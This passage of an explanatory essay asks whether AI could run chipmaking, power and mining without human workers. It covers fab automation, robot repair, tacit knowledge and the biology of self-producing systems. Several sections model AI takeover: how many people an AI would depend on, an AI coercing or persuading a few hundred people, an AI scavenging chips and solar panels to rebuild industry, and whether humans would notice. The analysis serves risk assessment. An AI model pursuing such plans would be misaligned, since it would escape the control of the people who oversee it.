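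An older forecast with a much longer timeline is weak evidence. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) had language models rate the difficulty of 21 technologies that AI would need to survive physically, and concluded that full independence would probably take more than a century. But one of the five runs reversed the order of difficulty, rating survival in space without human help as the easiest case. Yamakawa also warns against trusting the ratings too much.

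### What people still do in the plants

Chip factories are already among the most automated plants in the world. Overhead hoists carry wafers from machine to machine, and computers set most of the process conditions. Even so, the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries employs about 2,500 people at its factory in Malta, New York. It has invested more than $16 billion there, or about $6.4 million per employee.

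Much of the remaining work is maintenance. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung's new robot team will probably start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) describes a company video of Samsung's plans, rather than of a working factory, in which a mobile robot delivers parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid inspects it.

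Robots that already work in fabs mostly look for problems. Nexithon Technologies' *Atlas Enters a Chip Fab Four Years After Spot Learned the Route* (2026) reports that two four-legged Spot robots made more than 90,000 inspections at GlobalFoundries' Singapore plant between April and November 2026, or about 200 a day each. They patrol the floors below the clean room, among the pumps and gas lines. Finding a leaking pump is much easier than replacing it. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026) reports that the company will start testing the humanoid robot Atlas in early 2027, but GlobalFoundries has not published a list of tasks for it. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are reportedly developing common charging standards for mobile robots (Chen, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, 2026), which suggests that these rivals expect to use more than a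 few.

Most other sites in the chain need fewer people. These figures are rough:

| Site | Permanent staff | What runs without people | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip factory | Thousands | Moving and processing wafers | Repairs, installation, tracing faults |
| Large gas power plant | A few dozen | Adjusting output, emergency shutdown | Inspections, repairs, turbine overhauls |
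| Nuclear power plant | 500–1,000 | Emergency shutdown | Operation, refuelling, repairs |
| Highly automated iron mine | Hundreds or more | Trucks, trains and some drills | Repairs, loading explosives, surveying |
| Large data centre | 50–200 | Computing, most cooling | Replacing failed parts, repairing pumps and cables |

A site depends on more people than its permanent staff. A gas plant with 40 employees calls in specialists from the turbine maker for major overhauls, and a nuclear plant hires hundreds of temporary workers each time it refuels.

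### Poor hands and short lives

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but disagree about why. Lee blames their bodies, pointing out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Cotra thinks the main problem is more likely control, as she believes it was for self-driving cars.

One way to separate the two is to have a person control the robot. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University cooked a meal this way, using a two-armed robot with simple two-fingered grippers. This supports Cotra on kitchen work, but it doesn't show that such grippers could service a lithography machine. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though people might first have to fit machines with bigger knobs.

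His point about durability is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself. Lee contrasts this with a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, which is at most 168 hours of work. If each repair takes 17 hours of another robot's time, the fleet spends about a tenth of its time on repairs and has the rest for other work. If a repair takes 168 hours, including the work of making the spare parts, the robots can do nothing except repair one another. A closed system therefore needs robots that take little time to repair, even if they break down often.

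Lee also argues from experience with simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but they still are not. He suspects the reasons are a mixture of poor reliability, repair work and thin profits.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that workers have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. The research group AI Impacts likewise describes much chipmaking knowledge as local, passed on through apprenticeship, and hard for other organisations to copy. China's long effort to build its own lithography machines is consistent with this.

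Small errors matter in chipmaking because the process has so many steps. In a 500-step process, 61% of the chips work if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, but fewer than 1% work if each step succeeds 99% of the time. A newcomer could therefore understand each step almost completely and still make very few working chips.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent AI will be able to learn new tasks quickly from textbooks and experiments. There is some evidence for the first claim. In Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026), SK hynix says it is turning its engineers' judgements into data for AI, and that processing times in areas such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis have fallen by more than half.

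Evidence for the second comes mostly from software. Redwood Research describes AI completing projects that would have taken people many months, largely because it could keep testing its work and correcting mistakes. Feedback in a chip plant is much slower. If each trial batch takes three months, 20 successive rounds of correction take five years, although a plant can test many changes in parallel. Lee's thought experiment is therefore a serious problem for an AI that has to take over a fab suddenly, but much less of one for an AI that has already worked beside the engineers for years.

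### Someone at every mine

Lee also objects that the remaining human tasks are spread all over the world. People climb poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawl under buildings to connect it. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of a job, that person has to be there.

A high level of automation can therefore save fewer workers than expected. Imagine a supply chain with 10,000 sites, each with one job that a robot can do 99% of the time. The remaining work adds up to 100 full-time jobs. But if problems can occur at any hour and must be fixed immediately, every site needs someone present around the clock, which takes about 42,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

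Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do such jobs, much as general language models learned many kinds of mental work at about the same time. Whether she is right depends on how well robots handle unfamiliar problems, not just one more common task. The driverless trucks at Australian iron mines are good evidence that machines can do repetitive work in remote places, but people still repair the trucks.

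### Would companies pay to remove the last workers?

Lee doubts that automating a fab would be hugely profitable, because it would mainly save wages. A rough estimate for GlobalFoundries' Malta site partly supports him. If each of the 2,500 people there costs $150,000 a year, the annual total is $375 million, about 2% of what the company has invested in the site.

Greater output could be worth more. According to Asia Business Daily, Samsung says its AI system has cut the time it takes to restore production after a fault by about two-thirds. In a fab whose machines stood idle for repairs 6% of the time, that would raise output by about 4%. SK hynix gives a similar reason for its plan to have an autonomous fab by 2030. One of its executives told a conference that chipmaking cannot expand as fast as demand for AI and that new fabs take a long time to build (The Korea Times, 2026), which is the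 kind of pressure Cotra expects.

But companies can gain most of the profit without replacing every worker. Lee expects them to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and pay a person to do the rest, such as carrying boxes of parts to a robot. If that person costs less than a machine that could do the same work, the company has little reason to automate the rest. Profit is therefore a good reason to expect highly automated fabs, but a weaker reason to expect a chain that needs no workers.

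### A thousand people or tens of millions

Cotra would prefer to track how many people AI depends on, because the number could matter long before it reaches zero. In Asterisk, she asked Lee about an AI population that needed only a thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee thought AI might be able to run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, but would need tens of millions of people to do it.

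Cotra then explained that she was imagining millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with only thousands of people helping. Lee still thought thousands of people would be too few because the tasks are scattered, though he couldn't say whether the right number was millions or hundreds of millions. The robots would also take time to make. Denain and Rivière estimate that the supply of reducers limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. At that rate, 5 million would take ten years.

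Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary for today's AI. This is plausible, since the world's chip companies employ roughly 2 million people and its mines about 20 million. Only a small share of the mines' output goes into AI, but a mine cannot run with only a small share of its staff. Nobody seems to have mapped the whole chain and counted the people in it, though Cotra would like someone to.

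She thinks the number matters for judging whether AI could take over against people's wishes. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would depend on the cooperation of much of society, while one that needed a few hundred might get by with people it had coerced or persuaded.

### How long would the stocks last?

If all people disappeared, AI could keep running for a while by using up existing chips, spare parts and fuel. This would not be closure, because nothing would replace what wore out.

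AI Impacts gives AI chips a lifetime of 5–7 years. Large cloud companies write off their servers over a similar period, usually five or six years, but partly because newer chips make old ones uneconomic. Many chips physically last longer. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips or their memory had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days, on a system of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. If every interruption had meant a dead chip, about 9% would have failed in a year. The table shows how long a stock would last at that rate, and at a more pessimistic one:

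| Chips still working | 9% fail each year | 20% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 7 years | 3 years |
| One tenth | 24 years | 10 years |
| One hundredth | 49 years | 21 years |

Ageing chips might fail faster than this, while running them cooler could make them last longer.

Power would run out much sooner in most places:

| Stock | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Diesel for a data centre's backup generators | 1–3 days |
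| Coal at a power station | 1–4 months |
| Fuel in a nuclear reactor | Up to 2 years |
| Solar inverters | 10–15 years |
| Solar panels | 25 years or more |

Without repair crews and operators, a large grid would probably fail within days or weeks. Most gas power plants have hardly any fuel on site and rely on a pipeline. A fault could shut down a nuclear plant before its fuel ran out, and nobody would be there to restart it. Most data centres would stop once the grid failed, even though their chips could have run for years.

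### Could AI rebuild industry from scrap?

A small system might not need the grid. One thought experiment from online debates about AI risk starts with a single AI as capable as a brilliant scientist. It runs on one solar-powered chip and has two robots, which collect chips and panels from empty houses and data centres and build more robots from scrap. Each find lets the AI run another copy of itself, and over a long time the copies rebuild the chip industry.

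A few servers with their own solar panels could keep running after people stopped maintaining the power supply, although a large data centre might well stop within weeks or months. A server with eight H100 chips uses about 10 kW. A 7 kW home solar system delivers about 1.2 kW on average, so the server would need the panels from about eight roofs. To get through 14 hours of darkness, it would also need 140 kWh of storage, or about two large electric-car batteries. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but a skilled electrician could rewire them.

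Robots are a more serious weakness, because the first few would have to keep one another working while doing everything else. Factories contain several million robotic arms, which are more durable than humanoids, but most are bolted to the floor. If the robots survived, then at the failure rates above, an AI system that needed only a hundredth of today's AI chips would have 21 to 49 years to restart chipmaking.

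Existing fabs would be of limited help because photoresist usually keeps for only 6–12 months and clean rooms would not stay clean. The AI could instead build electron-beam writers, which are slow but much simpler than EUV machines. At the speeds given earlier, matching one EUV machine would take about 65,000 single-beam writers. But a thousand of them could write all 30 layers of 17 wafers in six days, enough for about 10,000 chips of 1 cm². The AI would still have to make pure silicon and carry out all the other steps.

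Scavenging is therefore possible in principle, but relying on it would be very risky for an AI with long-term goals. AI Impacts argues that such an AI would first have to test whether it could run the whole supply chain, and that people could notice an AI practising chipmaking much more easily than they could detect hidden intentions. A commenter objected that the essay overlooks obvious partial solutions. Off-grid solar is one, but it solves only the power problem, and the AI would have to solve all the others before its robots or chips wore out.

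## Do living things make all their own inputs?

Most organisms can't build themselves from raw materials, as a fully closed lunar factory would have to. They are still an obvious comparison for a self-copying machine, because they grow, repair themselves and reproduce without a factory to supply their parts. Some theories treat self-production as what makes a thing alive or gives it a mind. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces this link partly to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose work equated life with mind.

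### What three organisms take in ready-made

Organisms don't make atoms, so all their mass comes from outside, but they take it in in very different forms. The table compares a human with *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that parasitizes people, and *Prochlorococcus*, an open-ocean microbe that gets its energy from sunlight.

| | Human | *Mycoplasma genitalium* | *Prochlorococcus* |
|---|---|---|---|
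| Energy | Food | Sugar from its host | Sunlight |
| Carbon | Other organisms | Its host | Carbon dioxide |
| The 20 amino acids in proteins | Eats 9, makes 11 | Takes in nearly all | Makes all |
| Vitamins | Eats nearly all | Takes in most | Makes those it needs |
| Fats | Eats two essential fatty acids, makes the rest | Takes in fatty acids and cholesterol | Makes all |
| Building blocks of DNA | Makes all | Takes in most of their parts | Makes all |
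| Genes | About 20,000 | About 525 | Roughly 2,000 |

Humans cannot make many of the substances they need. Nine amino acids must come from food, and if a diet contains too little of one of them, lysine, extra amounts of the other 19 amino acids do not help. Only microbes make vitamin B12, and an adult needs about 2.4 micrograms of it a day. This is less than two billionths of the mass of a typical diet, but a long shortage damages the blood and nerves. The liver usually stores enough B12 for a few years, so a person who stops eating it can stay well for a long time, as a factory with a stock of spare controllers can keep running.

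Vitamin C, the nutrient behind the name "vitamin part", shows how an import can become a necessity. Humans still carry a broken copy of the gene for the last step in making it. Their ancestors probably lost the ability without harm because they ate plenty of fruit, but people can't regain it when the fruit runs out.

*Mycoplasma genitalium* imports much more than *Prochlorococcus*, including amino acids and fats. It doesn't need the enzymes that make them, so it has only about a quarter as many genes. Importing chips shortens a factory's parts list in the same way.

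*Prochlorococcus* comes closest to full closure. It builds itself from water, carbon dioxide, dissolved minerals and sunlight, and can double in about a day. But it has little defence against hydrogen peroxide, which forms in sunlit seawater. In the ocean, it relies on other bacteria to keep the water habitable by removing most of the peroxide.

Whether the other two organisms "make themselves" depends on what counts as feedstock. All three can build copies of themselves from their usual food, but only *Prochlorococcus* can do so from minerals, water, air and light. The same question applies to the robots that assemble themselves from ready-made modules.

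### Reactions that make their own catalysts

The theory of autocatalytic sets deals with this question by requiring a list of what the surroundings supply. A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction without being used up, as enzymes do in cells. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, describes an autocatalytic set as a network of chemical reactions that catalyses and sustains itself. It has to meet two conditions:

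- A molecule from the set or its surroundings catalyses each reaction.
- The reactions can build everything they use from a "food set", the molecules that the surroundings supply.

A model with three reactions shows how this works. *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* introduces it as a simplified metabolism, and *Stability and robustness of asymptotic autocatalytic systems* writes out the reactions:

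| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| S + T → ST | STU |
| ST + U → STU | SU |
| S + U → SU | STU |

The food set is S, T and U, which come from outside and supply all the model's mass. The reactions can make everything else from these three molecules, including both catalysts, so the model meets both conditions.

The set still needs a seed, because in a vessel containing only S, T and U, no reaction has its catalyst and almost nothing happens. A little STU starts the first and third reactions, which make ST and SU. The second reaction can then use these to make more STU. A little SU alone would not be enough, because the second reaction also needs ST. The set also has to keep making its catalysts, since they break down over time.

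Whether the set is closed depends on its food set, the molecules its surroundings supply. If the surroundings stop supplying U, the set can't replace its catalysts and eventually stops. If they start supplying STU, the first reaction counts as an autocatalytic set by itself, because the definition in *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (2017) allows a catalyst to be food. By that standard, a factory that imported all its machines could count as closed.

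*Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks* (2018) describes food as basic building blocks that are freely available from the environment. This limit is sensible, but the mathematics does not enforce it, so whoever applies the theory has to decide what counts as food.

### Making the components and the boundary

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana and Varela propose a stricter standard called autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, which in turn keep the network going and form it into a distinct unit in space. A cell is the standard example because its reactions make the membrane that contains them.

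A car is not autopoietic, or self-producing, because its parts come from processes that have nothing to do with how the car runs. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, meaning they produce something other than themselves. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) applies the term to a car factory because the factory makes cars rather than more factories.

An autocatalytic set in a test tube also fails, because the glass keeps the molecules together and the reactions do not make glass. *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis* (McMullin, 2000) roughly describes autopoiesis as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation". An industry spread over many sites might not meet the requirement for spatial individuation even if it made every part it used, because it has no equivalent of a membrane.

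Autopoiesis does not require a system to copy itself. Maturana and Varela argue that reproduction is secondary, because a unit must exist before it can be reproduced. A mule is alive although it is almost always sterile. Autopoiesis is therefore closer to repair than to replication. A factory could in principle replace all its worn parts forever without being able to build a second factory.

They also treat autopoiesis as all-or-nothing, so it can't be measured with a closure ratio. But their own first model, a 1974 computer simulation, did not make all its own parts. *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) recreates this simulation, in which a catalyst turns pairs of particles into links, and the links join into a closed boundary around it. The catalyst itself came from outside the system, as Rubin and colleagues note, so it was a vitamin part.

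A later definition, quoted in *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, requires only that a system produce the components "whose internal production is necessary" to keep it operating as a unit. Animals that get vitamins from food can meet this definition, but whether a system meets it depends on how reliable the outside supply is.

Maturana and Varela claim that any autopoietic physical system is alive, and they reject the idea that people could never build one. Taken literally, this means an industry that produced all its components and its own boundary would be alive. But Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology "highly unlikely".

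### Materials and the things that shape them

In *Life Itself* (1991), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen distinguished what a process uses from what carries it out. When an enzyme turns sugar into something else, the sugar is the material cause and the enzyme is the efficient cause. Rosen argued that organisms are "closed to efficient causation", meaning they make all their own efficient causes but can import any amount of material.

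An enzyme needs something to make it, which needs something else to make it, but this chain can end if one catalyst does two jobs. In the three-reaction model, STU catalyses both the reaction that makes ST and the one that makes SU, which is the catalyst for making STU. Similarly, a lathe that makes parts for presses and for other lathes shortens the list of tools a factory needs.

*An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that closure doesn't follow from Rosen's mathematics and is a hypothesis that biologists would have to test on organisms. Vitamins are one difficulty for a strict reading of his thesis. The human body turns B12 into a working part of two enzymes, so it imports part of its own catalysts.

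In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) try to make Rosen's idea easier to apply. They define a constraint as something that affects a process but stays the same while the process lasts. Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen, and an enzyme constrains a reaction. Both wear out eventually, so other constraints have to help rebuild them. For example, a cell's ribosomes make an enzyme according to the instructions in a strand of RNA, and neither the ribosomes nor the RNA is used up.

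A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on another in the set and helps to maintain another. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not split into two separate closed sets, and that each constraint must depend *directly* on another, with no later step between them.

In an invented workshop, a furnace casts frames for lathes, the lathes turn shafts for presses, and the presses form shells for furnaces. The three kinds of tool maintain one another, so they form a closed set. The workshop also makes cars, which don't help maintain any of the tools, and checks its shafts with an imported gauge. The cars and the gauge are outside the set, but the set is still closed. Montévil and Mossio stress that closure is different from independence, and that closed systems always operate under some outside constraints.

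The workshop could buy all its metal as bars and sheets, make none of its own materials, and still be closed in this way. Conversely, a 100-ton factory that makes everything it contains except a 1-ton grinder for finishing bearings is 99% closed by mass. It still fails Rosen's test because it can't make one of its efficient causes. When the grinder wears out, the factory can't make new bearings, and its other machines will stop one by one.

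Montévil and Mossio's definition gives a less clear answer for this factory. The other machines could still form a closed set, with the grinder as an outside constraint, even though they would all eventually stop without it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) offers a way to report such cases. It recommends describing which constraints matter, which ones the system can regenerate and what it needs from outside, rather than answering yes or no. It treats a claim of closure as weaker if an experimenter or host supplies a supposedly internal constraint, or if the system can't regenerate it.

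### Is a lithography machine food or an enzyme?

These theorists wrote about organisms and chemistry, not industry. Maturana and Varela use a car as a contrast to living things, and Montévil and Mossio explicitly leave aside whether non-biological natural systems can be closed. Applying their ideas to chipmaking therefore extends their work.

An ordinary chip factory fails all the stricter tests because it sells its chips and buys nearly all its machines. A more interesting case is an imaginary factory that imports its lithography machines but makes everything else it needs, including its etchers, pumps and chemicals.

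One can treat the machines as food, as part of the surroundings like the B12 in a person's diet. The factory is then closed relative to a world that contains ASML. The definition of an autocatalytic set allows this. So does the later definition of autopoiesis, as long as deliveries are reliable enough that the factory doesn't need to make the machines itself. Most people would not say that humans fail to maintain themselves because microbes make their B12.

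But lithography machines are hardly "freely available". Microbes make B12 in many places, and people can get it from many foods, but only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If a lithography machine can count as food, so can an etcher or a pump, and a factory could then be called "closed" without making any of its own equipment.

On the other reading, a lithography machine is like an enzyme that the cell cannot make. It directs light onto a wafer and is essentially unchanged afterwards, so it is a constraint on the process, not a material like the photoresist or the tin droplets. The factory would therefore fail Rosen's test, however small a share of its mass the machines make up.

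| Standard | Does the imaginary factory pass? |
|---|---|
| Closure by mass | Nearly, if the machines are a small share of the total |
| Autocatalytic set | Yes, if the machines count as food |
| Autopoiesis, original definition | No, because it doesn't make all its components |
| Closure to efficient causation | No |
| Closure of constraints | Possibly, for the rest of its equipment |

The enzyme reading is better for judging whether the factory could keep running without suppliers, because it is based on what the machine does. The food reading is reasonable if deliveries are expected to continue, but its result then depends as much on the supplier as on the factory.

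Whether a system makes all its own inputs also depends on the period considered. Most lithography machines last for decades, so a well-equipped factory could run for a year without importing one, but probably not for a century. A cell can go without new enzymes for much less time, because many of them break down within hours or days. Montévil and Mossio also point out that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes it apart. A factory can therefore store spare machines for years, whereas a cell has to keep making its enzymes.

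A larger boundary around both the factory and ASML would include the lithography machines. The factory and ASML would depend on each other, since lithography machines contain chips. Montévil and Mossio suggest that a similar case, a group of people in which some hunt and others cook, is not strictly closed, because at least part of the dependence is indirect. Hunting feeds the group only after someone has cooked the meat. Likewise, chips help make lithography machines only after other companies have built them into circuit boards and motor drives. By this reasoning, the factory and ASML would probably be two systems that need each other, although they could still supply all of each other's machines.
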